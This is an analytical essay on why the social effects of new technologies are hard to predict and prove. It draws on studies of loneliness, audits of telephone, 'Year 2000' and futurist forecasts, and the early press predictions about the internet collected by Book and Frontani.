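# What the history of the internet teaches about predicting AI's unintended social effects

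## Forecasts, causes and unknown causal chains

The unintended social effects of a technology are changes in how people live that result from its use and that neither its makers nor its users had in mind. People argued about such effects of the telegraph, the telephone, radio and television. They have also argued about the internet, which the public began to use in large numbers in the mid-1990s, crediting or blaming it for changes in friendship, sleep, politics and the mood of teenagers. A similar argument about artificial intelligence (AI) spread widely after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

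These disputes raise the questions of whether anyone foresaw the effect and whether anyone could show afterwards that the technology had caused it. Researchers may prove an effect that nobody predicted, or never manage to prove one that someone predicted correctly. The internet is a good place to study both questions because it has about thirty years of predictions and measurements, compared with only a few years for AI chatbots.

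### Three questions about a new technology

Technology forecasters often fail to separate three questions: whether a technology will exist, how people will use it, and what that use will do to society. A prediction in 1990 that ordinary homes would have connections fast enough to carry films by 2010 would have been a forecast of an invention. "People will watch films at home and go to the cinema less" is a use prediction. "People will know fewer of their neighbours as a result" is a social-effect prediction.

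The social-effect prediction is the most demanding because the connections must arrive, people must use them as predicted, and that use must cause the social effect. Anyone can check the use prediction by counting cinema tickets, but counting neighbours can't show that watching films at home caused people to drift apart. They might have done so anyway because of longer commutes or more frequent moves, and there is no 2010 without films at home to compare with. Retrospective technology assessment, the systematic comparison of old predictions about a technology with what later happened, has on the whole found forecasts of effects less accurate than forecasts of inventions.

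### Steps that nobody has identified

A causal chain is the sequence of steps by which a technology leads to a social effect. For example, a girl gets a smartphone, keeps it by her bed and goes to sleep later. School still starts at the same time, so she sleeps less and feels low the next day. Researchers can test each of these steps separately, which they cannot do with the claim that phones make children unhappy.

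An unknown causal chain has at least one step that nobody has identified. That step may remain unidentified even after the effect appears. Identifying a step means knowing that it exists, which way it runs and roughly how large it is.

The step may be one that nobody has listed. Suppose the girl's parents have read about sleep and take her phone away at nine. Her classmates' group chat carries on until eleven, and at school the next day she feels low because she missed it, not because she lost sleep. Somebody listing the hazards of mobile phones in 1998 would have had little reason to include missing a group chat.

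People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, with four to eight branches such as a weak battery, a faulty fuel system and "all other problems". Both students and experienced garage mechanics were quite insensitive to what a diagram left out. Experts on a new technology lack even the years of experience with past failures that the mechanics could draw on.

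Sometimes people know that two steps in a causal chain are linked but not which causes the other. Short sleep can lower a child's mood, but low mood can also keep a child awake and on the phone, and the results of a single survey would look much the same either way. In other cases, people know the direction of an effect but not its size. A phone might delay a child's sleep by four minutes or by forty, and most parents would worry only about the longer delay.

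### The arithmetic of long stories

Let each of the girl's five steps be 80% likely, given that the steps before it have happened. The probability that all five occur is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%.

A reader who agrees with each step may well believe the whole story, even though it is twice as likely to be false as true. Detail makes this worse, because an added cause or motive tends to make a story feel more plausible but can only lower the probability that all of it is true. People who judge the more detailed story more probable are making a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

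The technology could still be harmful, because the girl may feel low by some other route. If there are fifty routes that nobody has written down, each with an independent 2% chance of producing a harm, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A forecaster could therefore be right to doubt every particular story about a technology and still be wrong to expect no effect. But the result depends heavily on the guessed 2%. At 1% per route, it falls to about 40%, and nobody can count unlisted routes, let alone estimate their chances.

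Both calculations are easy to misuse. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one such misuse the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at a chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky argues that people fail to imagine how different the world must be if the early stages have succeeded, so they set the probabilities of the later stages too low. He says they also forget that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities like 95%, so any outcome can look improbable if it is split into enough stages.

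Jeff Kaufman, whose own multi-stage estimate Yudkowsky had attacked in the same piece, replied that his figures already assumed success at the earlier stages, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, because the multiplication is correct and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which adding up slightly generous guesses for many separate routes makes almost any outcome look close to certain. For example, adding fifty independent routes at 2% each gives 100%, but the correct figure is 64%.

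### What a correlation can hide

Suppose a survey finds that people who spend more hours online are lonelier. The internet may be making them lonelier, but there are other explanations.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both technology use and the outcome, so that the two are correlated without one causing the other. For example, moving to a new city for work can leave a man with no friends nearby and lead him to spend his evenings online. In reverse causation, the outcome causes the technology use, as when people go online because they are lonely. Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo (2018) point out in *Loneliness and Social Internet Use* that most research on the subject has questioned people at only one point in time, which makes it hard to tell what caused what. They think loneliness and internet use influence each other.

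Reverse causation could also mean that loneliness reduces social internet use rather than increasing it. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* (Janssen, van Tilburg and colleagues, 2025) suggests this might happen among older adults, because a lonely person has fewer people to write to. To separate the possibilities, the study used four rounds of a long-running Amsterdam survey, conducted between 2011 and 2022. Repeated measurement helps show which change came first, but it does not rule out a third factor that causes both.

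A randomized trial addresses both confounding and reverse causation because chance decides which group each person joins. Almost everyone in rich countries is already online, so researchers usually have to test the effect of stopping rather than starting. In a deactivation experiment, they recruit existing users and pay or ask a randomly chosen group to stop using a service for a time. If those who stopped end up less lonely than those who carried on, neither a recent move nor earlier loneliness is likely to be the reason, since both groups should contain about the same number of newcomers and lonely people. However, these experiments measure the effect of a temporary break, which may differ from the effect of never having used the service.

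Even a sound trial doesn't show how an effect came about. One possibility is displacement, where the harm or benefit comes from what people stop doing in order to use a technology. An hour online may leave someone lonelier, whatever is on the screen, if it replaces an hour with friends. Someone who would have spent that hour alone loses no time with other people. Nowland and her co-authors contrast displacement with the stimulation hypothesis, that the internet reduces loneliness by strengthening existing friendships and offering new ones. They think the two are compatible, and that the result depends on how a person uses the internet. If some people in a group use it in ways that make them lonelier and others in ways that make them less lonely, the average effect may be close to zero even though many people's lives have changed.

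A technology can also have spillovers, which are effects of one person's use on people who do not use it, or who use it differently. Suppose a woman spends her evenings online, leaving her husband, who has never used the internet, with nobody to talk to. A survey that sorted people by their own hours online would count him as a lonely non-user, which would be a small piece of evidence that the internet prevents loneliness.

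A collective effect exists only because most people use a technology, so changing one person's use cannot reveal it. In a town where friends used to drop in on each other but now arrange everything through an app, a resident who deleted the app would miss invitations and become lonelier. If the whole town deleted it, people might go back to dropping in, and she might be less lonely than when everyone used the app. In that case, an experiment that had one resident at a time deactivate the app would accurately measure the harm of quitting alone, but anyone who applied the result to the whole town would wrongly conclude that the app reduces loneliness.

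Epidemiologists met a related problem earlier. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) explains that if everyone has the same exposure to a cause of disease, studies that compare individuals will miss the cause and identify only markers of susceptibility. If every adult in a country smoked twenty cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look hereditary. The remedy is to compare whole countries or decades, but confounding then becomes a serious problem again, because countries and decades differ in many ways besides their use of the internet.

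### How large is a small effect?

Studies of mood and loneliness use questionnaires with different scales, so researchers commonly report effects in standard deviations, which compare the size of a change with the ordinary spread of scores between people. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If a questionnaire on low mood has an average of 40 points and a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is one point. That would move a person from the middle of the population to a score higher than 54% of people originally had, a change too small to notice in a friend.

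The same point can matter across a population. Say that 10% of people score above a clinical cut-off, the level at which a doctor would look for illness. On a bell curve, that cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the cut-off is 1.18 standard deviations above the new average, and about 12% of people exceed it. Among ten million teenagers, that means nearly 190,000 more above the cut-off. Rose argued for prevention aimed at whole populations on a similar basis, that the many people at small or moderate risk may account for more illness than the few at high risk. *Establishing a Theory-Based Multi-Level Approach for Primary Prevention of Mental Disorders* takes up his argument for mental health.

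The example assumes that everyone moves equally. An average of 0.1 could also come from one person in ten, picked at random, moving by a full standard deviation while nobody else moves. The share above the cut-off would then reach about 13%, and the practical advice would be quite different, since it would make sense to look for the people who moved. Slight confounding could also produce an effect as small as 0.1, so a real effect of that size is very hard to establish, even though it may be worth a government's attention.

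### Why people fail to foresee effects

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He named five sources of the trouble:

- ignorance, since people must act before they know everything that bears on the result, and finding out more costs time and effort;
- error, above all the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again;
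- what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the intended result so badly that they do not consider any other;
- basic values, when people act because they think the act right in itself and so do not ask what else will follow;
- the prediction itself, which can change behaviour once it is public and so prevent its own fulfilment.

Of the causes of unanticipated consequences that Merton lists, only ignorance is simply a lack of information. A company that wants more users badly enough may overlook consequences that a disinterested person could have worked out. Self-defeating predictions make old forecasts hard to judge, because a warning that people heeded looks just like a warning that was wrong. Merton also cautioned that it is often hard to tell how far a supposed consequence resulted from the action in question.

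David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time the effects are plain, control has become expensive and slow. Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the car's design and use, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see these problems, but by then whole societies depended on cars.

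Even careful people know little about a new technology's effects, because the technology is still changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects become evident only as people deploy the technology, scale it up and fit it into social and economic life. That same process makes the technology hard to alter, because other things come to depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling also revisit his "hedging circle", in which a forecast makes itself come true. For example, energy planners expect demand to grow and build for it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows.

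Collingridge advised giving up on early prediction and preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. In practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs over high ones. Collingridge admitted that this approach sacrifices economies of scale.

Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to give up for flexibility without some idea of the harm. A planner in 1908 who could not imagine smog could not have budgeted for monitoring it. Collingridge's answer was that one can judge flexibility from the technology alone, without knowing what will go wrong. This is partly right, since a ministry can count how many schools depend on a single piece of software before it knows of any harm from it. But the ministry needs at least a rough forecast to judge what a way out is worth. Croy thinks rough forecasts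 are often available, because few technologies are wholly new. The effects of the electric car were far easier to predict in 1990 than those of the motor car had been in 1908. Croy would accept a more modest rule than Collingridge's, that some of the options under development should always be easy to reverse.

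## Audits of a century of technology forecasts

Croy's answer to Collingridge depends on rough forecasts of a technology's effects being available and useful. Researchers can check this because people have published predictions about new machines for well over a century, and most of the deadlines have passed. However, only a few researchers have checked enough predictions to calculate accuracy rates, and they have learned much more about forecasts of inventions than about forecasts of social effects.

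### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technological changes were significantly less accurate than predictions about the changes themselves.

Wise also sorted the forecasts into 18 fields. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* reports, in *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, that success rates ranged from 18% of 22 forecasts about housing to 78% of 18 about new materials. The median field scored 45%, and the middle half of the fields scored between 38% and 51%. Differences that small could easily be luck. If a field had twenty forecasts, each with a 45% chance of success, its score would fall outside 37% to 53% about half the time.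 The scores for housing and new materials are harder to explain by luck, but there is little reason to think that people in 1920 could foresee one typical field better than another.

Wise found that forecasters' general technical expertise was at best weakly related to their accuracy, and that their expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. People who predicted no change were about as accurate as those who predicted change. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, cite a later test in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate the success of a technology.

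One likely reason is that a technology's success depends on much outside any one expert's subject. An engineer in 1930 might have known whether a factory could make steel houses, but whether families would live in them depended on mortgage lenders, building codes and taste.

Wise chose forecasts he could judge right or wrong, which leaves out the vaguest ones. Even a clear prediction is hard to grade, because the predicted effect may occur for a different reason. Caslon Analytics' web guide *forecasting* includes the sociologist Daniel Bell's account of an example. In 1946 William Ogburn, a leading sociologist of social change, published a book on the effects of aviation in 21 areas of life. He thought aviation would probably reduce births slightly. Families had put off having children to afford a car, he reasoned, and some would do the same to afford an aircraft.

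Very few families bought an aircraft, so Ogburn's causal chain failed at its first step. Yet the American birth rate was much lower in 2000 than in 1946, so a grader who looked only at the birth rate would have to mark the prediction correct.

### What people expected of the telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied one technology in more depth. His *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) covers 186 predictions made over 65 years and sorts them using a four-part classification, which researchers later applied to the web. Book and Frontani report that some people forecast well and others badly, and that it was hard to say why. The best predictions came from people who considered the technology and its market together.

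Such people were unusual. Most of the predictions concerned the telephone's economic impact, but few drew on any analysis of the market. Sir William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, did consider demand. In 1878 he said that Americans needed the telephone more than the British did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. This was a reasonable description of 1878. But Preece seems to have treated the supply of cheap messengers as permanent, and he did not ask how much more useful a telephone would become once most of the people its owner wanted to reach also had telephones.

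Many people also misjudged what the telephone was for. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* reports that many early enthusiasts saw it as a way to broadcast. Alexander Graham Bell impressed the judges at the Philadelphia exhibition of 1876 with a recitation of Hamlet's soliloquy rather than a conversation. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary, which sent out news, stock prices, concerts and lectures. It eventually had more than six thousand subscribers, but radio put an end to telephone broadcasting.

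The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the day's public entertainments without leaving home. He expected the telephone to make this possible. It didn't in his century, but radio and television later largely did. His forecast is hard to grade because he foresaw the change in people's evenings but attached it to the wrong device.

According to Elon University's summary of the social predictions that Pool recorded, people expected the telephone to reduce loneliness, build new communities, strengthen democracy and let people move out of the cities. They also thought it would help criminals, harm the art of writing and invade privacy. Journalists and reformers, though not the telephone's developers or experts on policing, predicted that it would defeat crime. With so many forecasts pointing in both directions, somebody was almost bound to look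 far-sighted later, but that would not have helped a person in 1880 decide which forecast to believe.

Predictions were also less reliable the further they moved from the device itself toward its effects on society. John J. Carty, an AT&T chief engineer, predicted that a world telephone system would one day exist, make a common language necessary, and join all the people of the earth in one brotherhood. The telephone system exists, but people still speak thousands of languages and still go to war. Carty's engineering knowledge helped him with the first prediction but gave him no particular insight into the other two.

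Some of the social predictions loosely came true. Americans did move out of the cities, for example, but they were also buying cars, which explain the move at least as well as the telephone does. Pool's advice to study the market as well as the technology would not settle which was the cause. A telephone company can use market research to learn how many households will pay for a line, and this may considerably improve predictions of use, but the research won't show whether those households will see more or less of their neighbours.

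### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had been achieved by then.

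Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), describes how the grading worked. As Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains, eight judges with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities rated every forecast independently on this scale:

1. a truly remarkable prediction that has come true;
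2. a good prediction that has come true;
3. a prediction that might still come true;
4. a wrong prediction;
5. a prediction that made the judge wonder what the authors were thinking.

About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is stricter than it looks, because a forecast rated 2 by seven judges and 3 by the eighth averaged 2.125 and failed. The scale also mixes truth with impressiveness, so a true but unexciting forecast failed if even one judge doubted it.

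The best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation, for hours or for months, and the use of nuclear explosives in mining.

Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could call each of the hundred innovations highly likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but rejects this because the same book lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range corresponds to probabilities of about 17% to 83%, so each of the original hundred should have had a probability above 83%. At least 83 of them should then have come true, but only about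 45 did.

Albright divided the list of forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, but no more than about 50% were correct in any of the other fields, which included defence, health, transport, materials and lifestyle.

Albright's explanation is that computing and communication had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years, and that anyone could see this in 1967. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* suggests that one driver may have been Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

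### What a falling price can predict

A steady trend helps a forecaster because misjudging its speed often changes only the date when a prediction comes true. Suppose a forecaster in 1967 expects the cost of a calculation to halve every two years. By 2000 it would have halved 16.5 times, making a calculation about 90,000 times cheaper. If each halving actually takes two and a half years, the cost in 2000 is only about 9,000 times lower, so the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten. The cost would still reach the predicted level by 2008, so a forecast of cheap home computers would have come true eight years late. Human hibernation had no such trend behind it and still has not been achieved.

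Forecasters can still go wrong by extending a trend without looking at what produces it. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of well-known futurists, cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human lifespans every year. Kurzweil started from the claim that lifespans were already growing by almost half a year annually. Luu puts the figure at 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and points out that much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. These figures showed no sign that gains were accelerating in the longest-lived populations.

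Forecasters can also identify a price trend correctly but wrongly predict how people will use the technology. The British futurist Patrick Dixon saw in 1998 that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted, in Luu's summary, that homes would have a huge number of them by 2005. But a family had no use for a dozen phone lines at any price, and many people soon replaced the one they had with mobile phones.

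Price trends are even less useful for predicting social effects. A cheap call to one's mother might replace a visit, or it might be used to arrange one. Both guesses are sensible, and the price of the call gives no reason to prefer either. Forecasters also usually lack a steady data series to extend. In 1967, nobody had thirty years of comparable figures on loneliness. Albright's 80% is therefore encouraging for people who forecast devices, but it should not make anyone more confident about how those devices will affect family life.

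### Why graders reach different verdicts

In an earlier forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gave his impressions of many old predictions, though he said he had not done a systematic survey. He thought respectable opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically feasible. In his view, futurists judge feasibility far better, although they are often too optimistic about dates, but they show little ability to predict a technology's long-term social consequences or which working inventions will become popular products.

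One reader replied with the example of airships. Writers had speculated about them for two centuries before anyone could build a good one. The reader said nearly all of these writers were wrong about how airships would be used, because the uses depended on details such as the strength of the frame and the drag of the wind.

Muehlhauser later looked for evidence to replace impressions, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts made ten or more years ahead, partly because forecasters often stated them too vaguely to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. It is harder to judge a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, because the decade in which it came true depends on whether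 wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even this judgement about vagueness is open to dispute. In *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts Final Report*, an audit Open Philanthropy commissioned from a consultancy, Mullins judged that 761 of the 769 long-range forecasts were specific enough to assess and met several other conditions. Muehlhauser took his examples of vague forecasts from the same collection. Unlike Muehlhauser, the consultancy was apparently willing to decide what a forecaster probably meant.

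Similar choices contribute to a dispute about whether futurists have a decent record. In 2022 Arb Research, a small research consultancy, graded old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thought the results acceptable. Luu disagreed, having graded people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records, with scores of 7% for Kurzweil, 10% for Dixon and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. Some of the gap exists because the two sides graded different people, but differences in grading rules can explain much more of it.

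Imagine a futurist who made one hundred predictions. Twenty were right, twenty were partly right, twenty were wrong and forty were too vague to settle. Depending on the rule, that futurist has any of these scores:

| Grading rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only for fully right predictions, out of all 100 | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| The same, leaving out the vague ones | 20 / 60 | 33% |
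| Half credit for partly right ones, leaving out the vague ones | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Full credit for partly right ones, leaving out the vague ones | 40 / 60 | 67% |
| Full credit for partly right ones and for every vague one | 80 / 100 | 80% |

Graders have differed in how strictly they score predictions. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports an assessment in which about 80% of the predictions in H. G. Wells's *Anticipations* (1901) were at least partly right, but that figure doesn't show how many were entirely right. Luu graded much more strictly and did not score Kaku's statements that something "may" happen, since they are true whatever happens. Kaku's 3% came from half credit for a single prediction, and full credit would have raised it to 6%. These percentages imply that Luu graded only about seventeen predictions, so both are unreliable, though it is hard to see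 how one partial success in seventeen could count as a good record.

Partial credit does not explain every disagreement. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Kurzweil with 115 correct predictions out of 147, plus 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Without those 12, the figure is still 78%, compared with Luu's 7% for the list of predictions that the article cited. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about whether the predicted things had happened.

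An audit's results also depend on when it is done. Tom Forester, an Australian lecturer in computing, surveyed the promises of the computer age in a 1991 speech. *Megatrends or Megamistakes?* (Forester, 1992) reports that home shopping had "failed miserably" and home banking had flopped. Forester had good evidence. Viewtron, a Florida service that let people shop and bank from home, signed up only 5,000 customers and closed in 1986 after losing $50 million. Forester thought people liked shopping partly because it got them out of the house and let them run into friends. Thirty years later, a grader would mark the same predictions correct, or correct but late. Wise, who counted predictions on the way to fulfilment as successes, might have judged home shopping less harshly in 1991.

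Forester also listed consequences that he said the pundits had not predicted, including computer crime, viruses and the invasion of privacy. An ordinary audit would miss these because it scores only the predictions people made. A futurist who correctly predicted ten minor conveniences but overlooked the one serious harm would therefore get a perfect score.

A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan scores 100% in Luu's grading, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones. Muehlhauser wants audits to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or the continuation of an existing trend. The psychologist Philip Tetlock built such a comparison into his studies of political experts. He asked, for example, whether a country's growth would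 speed up, slow down or stay about the same, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. Most old technology forecasts don't include a list of alternatives like this. They also rarely include probabilities, which matter because a forecaster who is right half the time deserves more trust after claiming 50% confidence than after claiming 90%.

Luu and Wise seem to disagree about expertise. The accurate predictors in Luu's study knew their subject deeply and habitually learned from their mistakes, whereas Wise found that specific expertise did not help. I give more weight to Wise, since Luu admits to choosing the successful predictors from memory, which makes it easy to find a flattering explanation for their success. But both findings may be right, because having credentials in a field is different from studying why one's last forecast failed. Kaku interviewed over 150 scientists,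 and his forecasts were still inaccurate.

Predictions of social effects are hard to grade for all these reasons, and also because it is hard to establish cause. "Post-diction is almost as hard as prediction," Pool wrote, in a passage that American Heritage quotes. Some people in the nineteenth century hoped the telephone would reduce loneliness, and more than a century later nobody can say with confidence whether it did. A grader would have to decide what counts as less loneliness and find figures from before 1876, when nobody was collecting them. Even with those figures, the cause of any change would remain in doubt.

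## Press predictions about the internet, 1993 to 1995

Pool studied the telephone more than a century after its invention. In 2002, Book and Frontani, communication researchers at Elon University in North Carolina, applied his method to the internet, less than ten years after most of the forecasts they examined were made. With a group of students, they looked for predictions published between 1993, when the first easy-to-use web browser appeared, and 1995. They collected 244 statements, many of them from The New York Times, the technology magazine Wired, and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab.

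The choice of sources and search terms affected the findings. Wired often hired technology experts to write about other experts or themselves, and most of the forecasters had a stake in the internet. A teacher or psychologist who worried about the internet had little chance of appearing. The team also searched for articles containing words such as "predict" and "forecast", so they could easily miss fears not phrased as forecasts.

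### Sorting uses from changes in society

Book and Frontani sorted the statements into Pool's four types:

- Type A says that people will use the internet in a certain way. Negroponte, for example, expected software to assemble a personal newspaper for each reader.
- Type B says that people will use the internet in a certain way and that society will change in a certain way. The policy researcher Richard Sclove's warning that online shopping would close small local shops fits this description.
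- Type C says that wide use of the internet will change society, without naming a particular use. The writer Fred Hapgood thought, for instance, that it would make geography matter less in human relations.
- Type D covers everything else, such as a remark that the size of the internet would be hard to measure.

Type A statements are use predictions, while Types B and C are social-effect predictions. Type B is the most helpful to later researchers because, unlike Hapgood's forecast, it names a step in the causal chain that they can check. They can check whether people shopped online, and then whether the shops that faced the most online competition were the ones that closed.

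Book and Frontani showed the share of each type only in a bar chart without numbers. They found no significant difference between the telephone and internet predictions, though the internet predictions leaned more towards uses than towards changes in society.

Book and Frontani also declined to grade the predictions, because most were too vague to measure. Negroponte, for example, had predicted that people would set up personal electronic newspapers. By 2002 some had, but he had not said how many would. The decision not to grade was sensible, but Book and Frontani did not keep to it. They concluded that the forecasters had been right about several large changes and that a group of doubting journalists had been wrong. One supposedly wrong statement came from the analyst Michael Botein, who said in The New York Times in March 1993 that the United States was not ready for a data highway. But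 in the same article he called global data highways likely within twenty years. He was arguing only against building an expensive fibre-optic network too early.

At least eight entries in the catalogue appear twice, and another is probably misdated. In that entry, dated 4 October 1995, an economist named Sinai warns that internet shares might form a bubble and crash. Time, which published the article, dated its issues on Mondays, and 4 October was a Wednesday in 1995 and a Monday in 1999. The warning would also have been remarkably early in 1995, but by 1999 many people were warning of a bubble.

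### Forecasts with numbers and deadlines

Most forecasters used phrases like "in the years ahead", but a few gave a number and a date. The worldwide outcomes below are estimates by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and the retail outcomes are from the US Census Bureau.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinton Cerf, 1992 | 100 million American users by the end of the decade, and tens of millions more abroad | About 100 million Americans in late 1999, and roughly 180 million people abroad |
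| Vinton Cerf, 1994 | 300 million users by the end of the decade | Roughly 280 million in 1999 and 400 million in 2000 |
| Nicholas Negroponte, 1995 | One billion people connected by 2000 | Roughly 400 million in 2000, and one billion in about 2005 |
| Dave Chalk, 1995 | 5% of retail purchases online by the end of the decade | About 1% in the United States in 2000, and 5% in about 2012 |
| David Pescovitz, 1995 | Free internet access in almost all public libraries within ten years | True of nearly all American public libraries by 2005 |

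Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, forecast well in 1994. His number was off by about 7% if the decade ended in 1999, and too low if it ended in 2000. Negroponte's number was 2.5 times too high, but he was only about five years early. As with the falling price of computing, he was right about the direction but misjudged the speed. Book and Frontani thought Chalk, a technology commentator, had deliberately kept his figure low, but it was still about five times too high.

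TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) puts the number of Americans with internet access at some 50 million by the new millennium, but the US Commerce Department counted more than 116 million Americans online in August 2000. TIME's figure may count homes rather than people, since it is close to the number of American homes with a connection. Cerf's 1992 forecast for the United States would look twice too high if judged by TIME's figure.

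### Social claims that resist grading

A deadline does not make a prediction much easier to check when the rest of it is vague. In 1993 Wired quoted the engineer Bob Smith as saying that violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities would be a permanent part of the cultural landscape by 2015. Book and Frontani quote him in the present tense in their appendix, as if he were already living in 2015, but add "will" in their main text. He may have been describing an imagined future rather than making a forecast.

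If Smith meant this as a forecast, graders could defend different verdicts on it, because he did not say what he would count as a virtual community, as violence or as permanent. A lenient grader could cite Islamic State, which recruited Europeans online, and the Paris attacks of 2015. A strict grader could reply that Islamic State was hardly a virtual community, since it held territory and had an army, and that terrorists had attacked Paris long before the web existed. Another grader could cite Gamergate, the online harassment campaign of 2014 that drove several women in the video game industry from their homes, mostly with threats rather than violence.

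Other predictions are clear enough to check, but it is uncertain whether technology caused the outcome. In 1992 the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos said that the new technologies were widening the gap between rich and poor, both among nations and within them, and would widen it much further if left alone. Income gaps between countries have instead narrowed since about 2000, largely because China and India grew quickly. Gaps within many rich countries, including the United States, have widened since 1992, as he predicted, but trade, taxes and the decline of trade unions could also explain this.

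The novelist Robert Coover disagreed, saying that the gap would "not necessarily widen", a claim that would be true whether or not the gap widened.

### Isolation and addiction in the catalogue

The appendix has 25 entries under "Social predictions", two under "Community" and one under "Family", the headings where a prediction of loneliness would most likely appear. None of these entries predicts loneliness, addiction or harm to children's mental health. The entry under "Family" is Hapgood's forecast that every family would have its own mailing list and would soon have too much mail to read.

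Two entries come close to predicting isolation. Hapgood wrote in 1994 that the internet would let people spend more and more time with fewer and fewer others. He named no mechanism, and he may have thought this a good thing. Cerf said in 1992 that anyone without a connection would be cut off from the world community. His reasoning is easy to follow, since a person who stays offline loses touch when everyone else moves their conversations online. But this harm falls on people who do not use the internet, whereas later worries about loneliness were mostly about people who use it a great deal. Mitchel Resnick, another MIT researcher, expected computer use to become more sociable.

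Two warnings about addiction appear under other headings. In 1993 Mitchell Kapor, co-founder of a group that campaigned for freedom online, described a worst case in which networks hooked people on "electronic narcotics". He thought large corporations would control the content and sell instant gratification through sex and violence. In 1995 the journalist Evan Schwartz wrote that people would be able to gamble online in secret, at any hour, without family and friends to shame them when they lost. Schwartz's warning is easier to test because he identified a specific cause, the absence of other people's disapproval. A researcher could study, for example, whether gamblers hide online losses longer than casino losses.

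Book and Frontani also listed what the forecasters had missed, which Pool had not done for the telephone. They included the power of internet service providers such as AOL, intrusive advertising, the troubles of the US Postal Service, the boom in parcel delivery and the fall in companies' long-distance phone bills. They did not include loneliness, although researchers had reported the first measured effects of internet use on it four years earlier. A list of omissions reflects what seems important at the time of writing. In 2002 most Americans reached the internet through a provider like AOL, so it was reasonable to think that such companies would continue to control access to it.

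Some of the supposed omissions appear in the catalogue. Book and Frontani report only one reference to spam, but their appendix lists four entries under that heading.

### Clifford Stoll's right and wrong predictions

The lack of entries on loneliness also reflects what the researchers chose to record. In February 1995 Newsweek published an essay by Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had used computer networks for years. Book and Frontani took three passages from it, including Stoll's doubts about online shopping and his mockery of Negroponte's prediction that people would buy books over the internet. They left out his claim that "Computers and networks isolate us from one another". Elon University's separate, larger database of early predictions includes that claim, along with Stoll's remark that an online chat is a limp substitute for meeting friends over coffee.

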